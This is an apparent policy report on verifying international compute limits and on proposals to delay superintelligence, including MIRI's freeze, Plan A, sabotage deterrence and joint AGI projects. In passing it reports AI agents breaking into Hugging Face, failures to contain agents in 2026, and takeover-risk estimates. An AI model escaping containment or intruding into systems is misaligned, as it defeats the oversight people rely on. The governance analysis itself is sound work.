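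The first of those estimates looks optimistic. A year later, the pilots still covered racks of chips rather than data centres, though they were small projects, not a national programme. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot, which combines network taps and re-running on a rack of H200s. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, by the start-up Lucid Computing, describes a tougher test. Lucid is fitting its tools to a working cluster, and the institute that hosts the cluster will try to defeat them. Lucid does not see the attack plan in advance, and the partners have agreed to publish the results even if the tools fail.

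The field most needs that kind of test. Developers know which tricks their own tools can catch, and the earlier classifiers did worst against tricks their developers had left out of the training examples. A government would want its own experts to attack a method before relying on it.

### Would inspectors learn too much?

AI companies keep their models' parameters and training methods secret, as governments do with their military uses of AI. An inspector with full access could steal all these secrets. Harack and colleagues regard this conflict between openness and security as the central political problem for some agreements.

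One proposal is for the two sides to build and guard a neutral data centre together. A company would send its model there in encrypted form, with proof that its fingerprint matched the one taken earlier. The other side would send its tests, also in secret. The computers would run the tests and release only a result, such as "pass" or "fail", and neither side would see the other's material. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a small version, using security features in chips to run confidential tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

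This answers the objection in principle, but the neutral data centre would become one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. A simple sensor can leak secrets too. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* mentions researchers who worked out the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable. A sealed sensor that reported only alarms would reveal less than one that sent its recordings abroad.

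Locations are less sensitive than models. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Military computing is the hardest case, and Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from other secret equipment so that inspectors could one day visit them. An agreement could begin with commercial data centres, but each side would have to accept that the other's military might train models unobserved. Exempting more than a few thousand military chips could defeat a strict ceiling.

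Verification tools could also give their owners too much power, especially if a device that monitors chips can switch them off. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any use of such a switch.

### Would better algorithms make chip counts useless?

A ceiling on compute keeps a capability out of reach only while that capability needs more compute than the ceiling allows. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed by two-thirds each year. At first, the 10,000 missing chips could do about an eighth of a 10²⁷ run in a year. With algorithms two years newer, the same chips could in a year produce a model as capable as one from the original 10²⁷ run. If the compute needed fell tenfold each year, algorithms one year newer would be enough.

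The parties could lower the ceiling to keep up with improvements. At a threefold improvement each year, a ceiling of 10²⁷ would have to fall to about 1.4 × 10²⁴ after six years, and about 110 chips could exceed it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as ceilings come down. Monitoring declared chips would become more expensive but would still work, because inspectors check each of those chips anyway and could cut the power to a whole data centre as a last resort.

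Under an agreement, a hidden project might produce the most capable model in the world, because the operators of large data centres would be obeying the ceiling. In an open race, such a project would stay behind the frontier, since new algorithms help large data centres as much as small ones.

Baker and colleagues largely concede the objection. They doubt that an agreement to limit compute could keep a capability out of reach indefinitely, and see verification as a way to control the newest systems while governments prepare defences. States could gain more time by limiting chip production or large experiments on new algorithms. A chip count is therefore most useful in its early years, and states that start building a registry only after signing an agreement would lose some of those years.

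### The seismologists who started early

Research on verification can begin before any government is willing to accept a limit, because it doesn't commit them to anything. It can also make a limit more acceptable because, as in the race game, a state that can detect cheating early needs less trust in its rival. Harack and colleagues argue, for example, that new ways of verifying missiles helped make the American-Soviet treaty of 1987 possible.

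The best model is the Group of Scientific Experts, which the disarmament conference in Geneva set up in July 1976. The test ban of 1963 did not cover underground explosions, which can resemble earthquakes. The Group's task was to find out whether countries could detect underground tests by pooling their seismic records. It ran three worldwide trials but had no power to negotiate a ban.

In a 1984 trial, countries exchanged brief measurements, such as when a tremor reached each station. The trial showed that governments on both sides of the Cold War could share data routinely, but that analysts needed the full recordings. The Group agreed in 1987 to test exchanging both kinds of data, according to a Conference on Disarmament document, and American, Soviet and Chinese experts all presented research to it. In the main part of that second trial, in 1991, centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm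 and Washington each processed the data. Reconciling their results was cumbersome, so the Group switched to a single centre. The third trial began full operation in January 1995, while diplomats were negotiating the treaty, with stations sending their data to that centre.

Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna write in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* that the negotiators drew heavily on this work. All three belonged to the Norwegian institute that took part in it, and Ringdal was the Group's scientific secretary, so they had reason to stress its importance. But the record supports their account. Negotiations began in 1994, and the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. The monitoring network later detected India's and Pakistan's 1998 tests and all six of North Korea's.

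Good tools were not enough to produce the treaty. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor tests about as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, yet a full ban took almost thirty more years. The treaty is still not in force, because some of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so. The Group's achievement was to have a tested design ready when the Cold War ended and governments wanted a ban.

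Seismologists in Norway could record Soviet nuclear tests without Soviet consent because tremors cross borders. But researchers can measure the current in a chip only on site, so a trial of AI monitoring would need a host willing to let foreigners attach sensors to its computers.

The Group also had an official mandate, which connected its scientists to diplomats for twenty years. AI verification has no equivalent group, but the components of one exist. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to compare methods. The UN's Scientific Advisory Board has written a brief on AI verification, according to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by American, Chinese and European experts, discusses how the two countries could develop verification tools that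 both would trust.

A first trial could be as modest as the one in 1984. A neutral country such as Singapore or Norway would run a mix of training and inference on a few hundred chips for a month. American, Chinese and local teams would each receive the same power and network recordings and say what they thought the chips had done. The host could then reveal the answer. If the teams disagreed, they would know about the problem before a treaty depended on this method.

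## What would an agreement to delay superintelligence require?

To delay superintelligence, governments would have to decide what developers must stop doing, who enforces the rules and when the delay ends. Two American non-profits have worked out the most detailed answers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants to freeze AI near its present abilities, possibly for decades. The AI Futures Project wants to let AI improve under supervision until it matches the best human experts, then hold it there for about five years before letting it advance further. Under a third approach, which needs no agreement at first, each power would threaten to sabotage any rival that tried to reach superintelligence alone.

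### MIRI's freeze

MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, forbids AI training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations. It requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. The upper limit is low enough that it would have ruled out training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models.

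Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40% of full speed, they would perform 10²² operations in about 18 days and 10²⁴ in about five years. A small laboratory could therefore pass the lower ceiling unnoticed but would need years to reach the upper one.

Better algorithms would shorten that time. If they improved threefold a year, the rate MIRI cites, then after a year and a half, 16 chips running for a year could produce a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today. A single invention can also bring a large gain. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

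The agreement therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or would undermine verification. The proposal concedes that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and it would exempt AI for specific uses, such as self-driving cars. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned work, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistle-blowers and intelligence agencies.

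MIRI would introduce all this in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. But in its November 2025 draft, it warned that governments had to act before anyone trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, or that could do much of the work of AI research. After that, governments would also have to control how models are run, which is more intrusive. Since then, AI agents have broken into Hugging Face, and Amodei has said that AI is increasingly speeding up its own development. An agreement signed in 2028 would probably need rules for running models as well as training them.

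### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents its proposal, Plan A, as a story told year by year. The authors call it a recommendation and not a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the group, told Lawfare that the story "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, sets out the main events:

| Year | What happens in the scenario |
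|---|---|
| 2027 | Congress passes a law on AI transparency that changes little |
| 2028 | AI dominates the American election, and data centres under construction cost twice the US military budget |
| 2029 | The United States proposes a deal, China accepts, and both pause all new training |
| 2030 | Training resumes under shared rules; without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived about now |
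| 2032 | The economy grows by about 50% in a single year |
| 2035 | AI equals top human experts in every field, and developers stop making it more capable |
| 2040 | Regulators loosen the limits, and a careful move to superintelligence begins |

In 2029, companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million, are the first to declare them. Within a year, the count covers every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents worth $18 million. Each side sends inspectors to the other's data centres and becomes confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of compute.

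After 2030, existing companies train the models and each country regulates its own. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains that both countries raise a ceiling on capability at the same time and rate. Companies must publish nearly all their research, so that rivals and outside experts can spot dangers, but they keep model parameters secret. Regulators steer progress toward bigger data centres and away from better algorithms, because people cannot take back an algorithm the way they can switch off a data centre.

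From 2035, developers keep the expert-level systems in guarded data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. Millions or billions of the expert-level systems work on alignment. The authors think such precautions could contain AI at this level but not a superintelligence.

### How many hidden chips are too many?

If 2,800 chips are 0.001% of the total, the scenario's world has 280 million H100-equivalents in 2029, and the hidden 1% is 2.8 million. Investigators find half of these with satellite images, and the two governments offer cash and an amnesty for the rest. The remaining 1.4 million could in theory perform about 1.8 × 10²⁸ operations in a year, 18 times the highest training limit anyone has proposed for such an agreement. A secret project would first have to gather the chips from many owners and link them. According to Astral Codex Ten, which puts the hidden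 share at 1.5%, the team calculated that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage this way.

MIRI argues that the number of hidden chips matters as well as their share of the total. This objection is stronger in the later years of Plan A. While the legal projects keep improving, a covert project with 1% of the compute falls further behind. But from 2035 the legal projects stop improving for five years, and the covert project can catch up.

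Chip smuggling shows how uncertain such counts are now. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. It puts the most likely figure at 660,000, about a third of China's compute. Inspectors with China's help and access to sellers' records would count more accurately. Even if they missed all 660,000, the two sides could still meet the 1% target, because that is only 0.24% of the scenario's 2029 total.

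### Making breakout unattractive

By 2034 the world in the scenario has 60 billion H100-equivalents, more than 200 times as many as in 2029. If the deal collapsed, either country could start a far faster race than the one the deal had prevented. The two governments therefore agree to "mutually assured compute destruction". China builds its new data centres in Canada, and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal failed, American and Canadian forces would try to seize the Chinese sites, so China would destroy its machines first. The United States would do the same at its sites in Mongolia, so each country would lose its own compute by breaking the deal.

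Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that this leaves the pause unstable. A defector could secretly apply all the software techniques that the deal bans to an enormous stock of chips at once, and might reach superintelligence within a week. A government that feared this would be tempted to go first. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, Thomas Larsen, the scenario's lead author, accepts that a large stock of chips is worth having only if secret projects are a serious threat and both verification and the destruction plan work.

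The third condition looks the weakest. The owners would have to destroy their machines within days, before a defector could use them, and an American president would first have to put a large part of American compute in a country between China and Russia. MIRI considered the simpler safeguard of dismantling the chips and the factories that make them, but chose to keep the chips. With both gone, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the use of today's AI.

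A supporter in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed the opposite mix, with tight limits on chips and fewer on algorithms. He thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. One of the scenario's authors called the proposal competitive with Plan A.

### Stop altogether, or keep improving?

*AI 2040* also describes a complete halt, called Plan S, which resembles MIRI's agreement. It says Plan S might be better than its own plan, but rejects it because it expects even a well-run halt to collapse within a decade or so and lead to another race, with less progress on safety to draw on. Astral Codex Ten points to the START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, which lasted about three decades, and the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years.

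MIRI gives more weight to the danger of continuing to develop AI. Systems as capable as top experts might be too weak to solve alignment or too untrustworthy to use for it, and their developers might not be able to tell. The choice therefore depends on how long a deal between the United States and China would last, and on whether stronger AI's benefits to safety research would outweigh the danger to everyone.

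Eli Lifland, a co-author, estimated how well each alternative to a complete halt would work if the US government tried it from early 2029. Hamamoto reproduces his figures and the range of odds that five authors gave for each plan happening.

| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
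|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| Sabotage China and use the time for safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| Slow down through domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| Leading company slows down by itself | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| Race | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

These are guesses, and Lifland is not confident in the exact numbers, but they are still useful for comparing where to put effort. If a campaign shifted ten percentage points of probability from racing to Plan A, the overall chance of avoiding a takeover would rise by 4.7 points. The same shift from racing to domestic regulation would raise it by 2 points. A campaign for domestic rules would therefore be the better use of effort if it were at least 2.4 times as likely to succeed.

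### Would both governments sign?

Chinese leaders might like Plan A because they are behind and, as Astral Codex Ten points out, an enforced tie is better for them than losing. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan attracts China with the concessions Washington is least likely to accept, which are access to algorithms and time to catch up. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

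The scenario's own figures support him. The United States would get 35% of the world's compute and robots, China 20%, and everyone else 45%. By Epoch AI's estimate, China has received about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States since 2022. Under the deal, China would have more than half as much. An American government would agree to that only if it were very frightened of superintelligence or expected to lose its lead anyway.

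### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, starts from the opposite assumption, that rivals will not trust each other enough to sign anything. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting the rival use it to gain control of the world. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The attacks could escalate from spying and covert interference in training runs to open cyberattacks and finally to missile strikes on data centres.

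Sabotage could lead to an agreement by making racing less rewarding. In the race game with a 30% danger, racing alone is worth 3.5. Suppose sabotage succeeds 60% of the time and leaves the racer with 1.4, as if both had raced. Racing alone is then worth only 2.24, and the trust a state needs before it will hold back falls from 74% to 44%. Two governments that expect to sabotage each other's projects may prefer inspections, which are cheaper and safer. The strategy also recommends some of the same steps, including clear warnings about what would provoke an attack and inspections to prevent false alarms.

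Enforcing a delay by threatening to attack rival projects could also lead to war. Nuclear deterrence is easier to maintain because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, whereas a bid for superintelligence may look like ordinary product development until very late. A government could wait for certainty until it was too late to stop the bid, or act early and bomb a harmless project. The target would also have good reason to hide its data centres and spread them out, which would make later inspections harder.

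Past attempts to stop rival weapons programmes give mixed support to the strategy. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger secret programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 war. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations discussed attacking China's nuclear sites and sounded out the Soviet Union, which showed no interest. China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The United States held back even though it had overwhelming military superiority over China, and it would have much more reason to hold back now that China has hundreds of nuclear weapons.

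In the *AI 2040* version of this route, cyberattacks escalate to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president has to choose between handing control to AI systems and moving closer to war. *AI 2040* suggests that a well-run version might gain more time than a slowdown by one company. It also warns that a government could easily carry out the sabotage but skip the slowdown meant to justify it.

### What governments would do first

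The three approaches overlap more in their first steps than in their goals.

| Approach | Steps for the next two or three years |
|---|---|
| MIRI | Transparency and confidence-building measures between states, and a text ready for leaders to adopt |
| Plan A | Transparency from AI companies, more AI experts in government, chip tracking, enforcement of existing export controls, research on verification |
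| Deterrence | More intelligence on foreign AI programmes, offensive cyber capabilities, stronger reporting rules for American developers, more domestic chip production |

The Center for AI Safety recommends the steps in the last row. Under all three approaches, governments would learn more about who is building what. Most of these steps would be useful even if leaders never agreed to a pause. Preparing offensive cyber capabilities is the exception, because China could take the preparations as a threat and speed up its own work. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends using the US-China dialogue to prepare verification measures, which would keep an agreement possible without committing either side to one.

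Plan A's deal may come too late. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that he saw about a 50% chance that AI would automate the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028, before the deal begins. He suggested cutting the share of compute that leading laboratories spend on AI research from about half to about 10%.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August, describes four rules that Washington could adopt without waiting for China:

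1. Companies temporarily stop improving their models, including those they use only internally.
2. Companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. That leaves 5% for making models more capable.
3. Companies use AI for their own research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. Outside assessors estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company has to stay below a maximum.

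The group would adopt either the second rule or the third, but not both. It prefers the fourth in principle, because that rule rewards companies for making AI safer as well as for slowing down. Its example of a maximum is a 1% chance of catastrophe per company per month, which adds up to 40% for three companies over 17 months. American aviation rules, which the group cites for comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The 1% figure is so high because the group assumes the United States has to stay ahead of a China that has not slowed down.

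### States outside the deal

MIRI estimates that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that someone else would catch up perhaps two years into a pause by both countries. The first estimate may already be too high, since the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind. Both blueprints therefore need almost every country to join, or at least to go without advanced chips.

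Members would begin with export controls on chips and chipmaking machines. If a country went ahead anyway, MIRI's draft provides for diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions, then other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. That last step relies on the same threat as *Superintelligence Strategy*, but the two strongest powers would make it together and under agreed rules, so they would be less likely to fight each other over it. Even so, neither could safely bomb a data centre in Russia or India.

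Open-weight models would weaken export controls, because a non-member with few chips could start from a strong model and improve it. Plan A recommends against publishing the weights of frontier models for this reason, and because users can easily remove the safeguards. Most of the burden of any rule against publishing models would fall on Chinese developers.

### Who would control the enforcers?

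MIRI's draft gives the two countries strongest in AI the first seats on its governing council, a register of the world's chips, and the means to watch researchers. They could use these to protect their own position. Under Plan A, other countries would be "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", according to Astral Codex Ten.

MIRI replies that the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. That is a good argument against doing nothing, but it doesn't make the council safe. MIRI also suggests safeguards, such as giving the enforcers narrow powers, requiring several countries to approve their use, and making the enforcers' actions public.

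Governments could also abuse the rules at home. The AI Futures Project admits that an official who disliked a company could pressure the assessors to call it dangerous. A rule that sets the same percentage of compute for every company is harder to misuse, but it slows safe work as well as dangerous work. Séb Krier, an AI policy commentator, warned that Plan A would expand state power in the name of transparency. The project replied that governments already have strong powers over AI companies, and that publishing the research would let citizens see how officials used those powers.

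### Is delay worth its price?

Delaying superintelligence would lead to more deaths from disease if AI would otherwise have found cures sooner. Suppose faster AI would save a million lives a year. A ten-year delay would then lead to 10 million deaths, about one-eighth of 1% of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worth it if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than an eighth of a percentage point. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 10% would easily accept the delay, provided that it really reduces that chance.

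The repeated failures to contain agents in 2026 are evidence that developers cannot yet control even current systems reliably. Some critics, however, doubt that there is a serious danger. Semafor reports that accelerationists dismissed Plan A along with the idea that superintelligence would destroy humanity. Other critics regard AI as a normal technology that societies will absorb gradually. People who hold either view have no reason to make sacrifices for a pause.

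Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, accept that governments may need to regulate AI heavily but deny that safety requires slower progress. They would avoid strict rules for now and build up governments' ability to write good ones later. This approach does little harm if danger becomes visible gradually, but it fails if a system becomes uncontrollable before officials realise it. MIRI wants to stop early because of that possibility.

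A delay could also increase the danger. Astral Codex Ten lists pandemics and nuclear war among the risks that AI might help reduce, and these risks would continue during a pause. If the pause then collapsed and governments raced with more chips than before, the delay would have led to deaths without achieving anything.

The promised benefits of Plan A deserve more doubt than its case for caution. Plan A predicts that the economy will grow by 50% in 2032 and that each American adult will receive a dividend of $45,000 that year, rising to about $1 million by 2035. People elsewhere would receive an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, suspects that any scenario with 50% growth in a year is "science fantasy". If growth were much slower, the case for avoiding a catastrophe would stand, but governments would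 have less money to compensate people who lost their jobs or investments.

### Publishing research without slowing down

A commentary also titled *AI 2040* asks whether Plan A is actually a deal. It criticizes the bargain but welcomes the transparency measures, arguing that people can't form sound views about AI unless researchers can openly reproduce how it works. Governments could adopt these measures without capping training or counting every chip.

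Publication would also reduce the reward for racing, because a company that had to publish a better algorithm would pay for the discovery while its rivals shared the benefit. With the details public, outsiders could look for hidden loyalties in a model's training, and independent researchers could test a developer's safety claims.

But transparency alone could make the race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that rivals who can see how close the race is may cut more corners. Published methods would also help those who are behind catch up, including secret projects and states outside any agreement. One critic in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement instead wants criminal penalties for spreading advanced AI research. That would slow everyone down, but it would also hide safety problems from the public. If only Chinese and American officials knew an efficient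 way to build superintelligence, either government could use it in secret.

Transparency would therefore work best with a limit on how fast companies can act on what they learn. Governments could begin with disclosure of safety tests, incident records and what companies use their compute for, which would help outsiders without giving anyone a better algorithm.

### How does a pause end?

MIRI's draft suggests lifting the limits once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence, and governments can prevent misuse. In Plan A, regulators decide when AI is trustworthy enough to continue. The commentary on the deal objects that the plan has no procedure for making such decisions. If Chinese assessors declared a system safe in 2037 and American ones disagreed, the plan would provide no way to resolve the disagreement.

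Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for a model in earlier treaties on weapons and the environment. None names a condition that would show the danger had passed and end the treaty. He then rated several possible conditions for relaxing limits on AI:

| Condition | Tracks the real danger | Easy to verify | Leaves states free to decide | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
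| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

The conditions for ending a delay that are easiest to check are poor guides to whether AI is safe. If the delay ended on a fixed date, developers could stockpile chips and plans while they waited. If it ended after a long period without incidents, someone who wanted to prolong it could cause an incident on purpose, and the lack of incidents would be little evidence about the stronger systems that the agreement had kept developers from building.

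Safety tests can mislead too. In a case Finke describes, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a model produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. An agreement that relied on the first test would have lifted its limits too soon.

Finke recommends an initial term of five years. A new organisation would use that time to work out when development could safely resume, considering the risks of rogue AI, misuse and damage to society. If the parties could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the pause by two years or end it. A state could also leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest data-centre construction has taken so far. He includes this exit mainly because a state outside the agreement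 might catch up, and would leave it out if there were no such state.

The five-year term would make the agreement easier to sign, but if an extension needs everyone's consent, one government can restart the race by refusing. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size and number of battleships, lapsed at the end of 1936 after Japan gave notice in 1934, and the main naval powers began building again. Governments could instead keep the limits on AI in force until both Washington and Beijing agreed to change them. But either country could then block progress indefinitely, and a state that felt trapped might cheat.

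Raising the limit in small steps, as Finke envisages, would make each decision less dangerous. The first step could raise MIRI's limit from 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁴ operations, still less than DeepSeek-R1 needed. Both governments would have to approve every increase, and either could demand a return to the previous limit if tests went badly. For a reversal to work, developers would have to keep each new model in secured data centres until the tests were complete.

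## Would joint development or shared gains bring more states in?

A pause requires governments to give something up, so they may agree more readily if they also gain something. Several authors propose that a state give up its chance of winning the race alone in exchange for a guaranteed share of the gains, a vote on how the technology develops, or both. The states could build the AI together, or let the leader build it and share only the earnings.

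### A certain share or a gamble

Suppose the leading country has a 60% chance of winning all the gains from advanced AI, and its only rival has a 40% chance. They could instead agree in advance to split the gains 60 to 40. On average each gets the same either way, so a government that values every extra dollar equally has no reason to prefer the deal.

Most people value their first million dollars more than their tenth. Suppose, to reflect these diminishing returns, that a share *x* is worth √*x*. The gamble is then worth 0.6 to the leader, while a guaranteed 60% is worth √0.6, or about 0.77. The leader would settle for a guaranteed 36%, because √0.36 is 0.6, and the rival would settle for 16%. They could give the remaining 48% to the rest of the world and still do as well as by racing.

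A government that wants dominance, however, may value 60% of the power at far less than 60% of the value of total power, because whoever holds the rest can still resist. If a share *x* is worth *x*², the guaranteed 60% is worth only 0.36, and the leader prefers the gamble.

| What a share *x* is worth | Least the leader accepts | Least the rival accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* (every dollar counts equally) | 60% | 40% | 100% |
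| √*x* (diminishing returns) | 36% | 16% | 52% |
| *x*² (wish for dominance) | 77% | 63% | 140% |

If both governments want dominance, the shares they demand add up to more than 100%. A leader that wants dominance could still make a deal with a rival that mainly wants wealth, since they would accept 77% and 16%. If racing carried a 50% chance of a disaster that left both with nothing, and a deal avoided it, even two governments that wanted dominance could just reach a deal, since they would accept about 55% and 45%.

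Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, think most people have diminishing returns to power as well as wealth, and would rather be sure of controlling their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives. But the leaders of great powers may not be typical. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, accepts that many actors care about their rank, which no amount of wealth can satisfy, so a country could still object to being second even if it became a hundred times richer.

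### MacAskill's joint project

In January 2026, Forethought published the philosopher William MacAskill's detailed design for a joint project. He wants one project to have at least a temporary monopoly on AGI so that it can slow down at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking it. He also wants to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence.

The project would have nine founding countries. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence with one another. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, matter to the chip supply chain. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

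The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Countries "in good standing" would receive 10%, half of it divided equally and half by population. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies would have none.

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include which company builds the AI, what limits to put on its values, and when to release it.

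MacAskill's draft treaty omits the requirement for the founders' consent. The omission matters because, if companies bought all of the 23% on sale, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 voting points, or 67.5%, enough to make even the major decisions alone. Allies negotiating such a treaty would need to restore the requirement.

Members could train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations only if the project approved and could check that the model would not automate much of AI research. That limit is a thousand times MIRI's. The project would hire one or more companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, because he thinks a large lead would let the developers stop and start safely. Someone who shares MIRI's view of the danger would expect the project to bring disaster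 sooner.

Countries outside the project would be in good standing if they stayed below the training limit and did not attack or hack members. Those in good standing would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products, and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

The outsiders' share of the profits would be small. If all 193 UN members were in good standing, a country with 1% of the world's people would receive about 0.08% of the profits from the reserved equity. If profits were $10 trillion a year, that would be about $7.6 billion, or roughly $90 per person.

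China could buy at most 23%. That would satisfy a rival that mainly wanted wealth, which would settle for 16% in the example above. But China would need a third of the votes to block a major decision alone. The design therefore suits American allies better than it suits China, the country whose restraint matters most to Washington.

MacAskill has also become less sure that the world needs such a project. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he now expects a milder acceleration when AI starts improving its own software, and now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to solve alignment.

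### CERN and Intelsat

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, is another common model. Twelve states founded it in 1954. Members contribute roughly in proportion to national income, each has one vote on the governing council, and the laboratory publishes its results. Small countries would have much more influence in an AI laboratory with these rules than in MacAskill's project.

Bostrom doubts that an AGI laboratory modelled on CERN could keep its secrets with staff from all over the world, a problem that particle physicists do not have. He also points out that it would not stop companies or governments from running competing projects. States would need a separate agreement to prevent those. CERN is probably a better model for safety research, where publication is usually the aim, than for building AGI.

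MacAskill prefers Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites, as a model. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which he wrote with Rose Hadshar, tells its history. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement in August 1964. Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the network. The United States started with 60.1% and was guaranteed at least 50.5%.

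For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States needed another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%, so some Europeans had to agree. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered every continent by 1969. A permanent agreement took effect in February 1973 and capped the American share at 40%. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

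| | CERN | Intelsat in 1964 | MacAskill's project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | One per member state | By use of the network, US 60.1% | By equity, US 52% |
| Funding | Contributions by national income | Investment by members | Investment by members and companies |
| What members receive | Research | Satellite service, profits and technical information | Profits, influence and the right to buy advanced chips |
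| Limit on rival projects | None | Discouraged until 1973 | No large training runs without approval |

The United States could have built the satellites alone. It invited partners because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and a network that reached poorer countries, and because it needed other countries to allow ground stations on their soil. It has another reason to share AI, because it relies on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to make its advanced chips.

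But the Americans gave up votes in 1973 partly because they expected their technical lead to shrink. They accepted less influence later in exchange for control at the start, and their partners could expect more bargaining power when the talks reopened. MacAskill's draft also promises permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. If AGI widened the leader's advantage, the other members would enter those talks with less power than they have now.

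The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat in its early years and set up a smaller rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intelsat is therefore good evidence that a leading country will share some control with its allies, but not that its main rival will accept the terms.

### Sharing without building together

A leader in AI could share its gains without letting others into its laboratories. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things the leader could share: the resources for making AI, access to finished systems, and money.

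Sharing resources such as chips or training methods is the riskiest option. It can bring a rival close enough to think it might win, and so draw it into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. Renting out computing time is safer than handing over chips, because the owner can check what users are running and cut them off.

Access to finished models helps people who will never train one. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of the average income in the poorest countries. Companies could charge less there, or governments could subsidise access, as donors do with vaccines. Neither step would help people without a reliable internet connection, about a third of the world's population.

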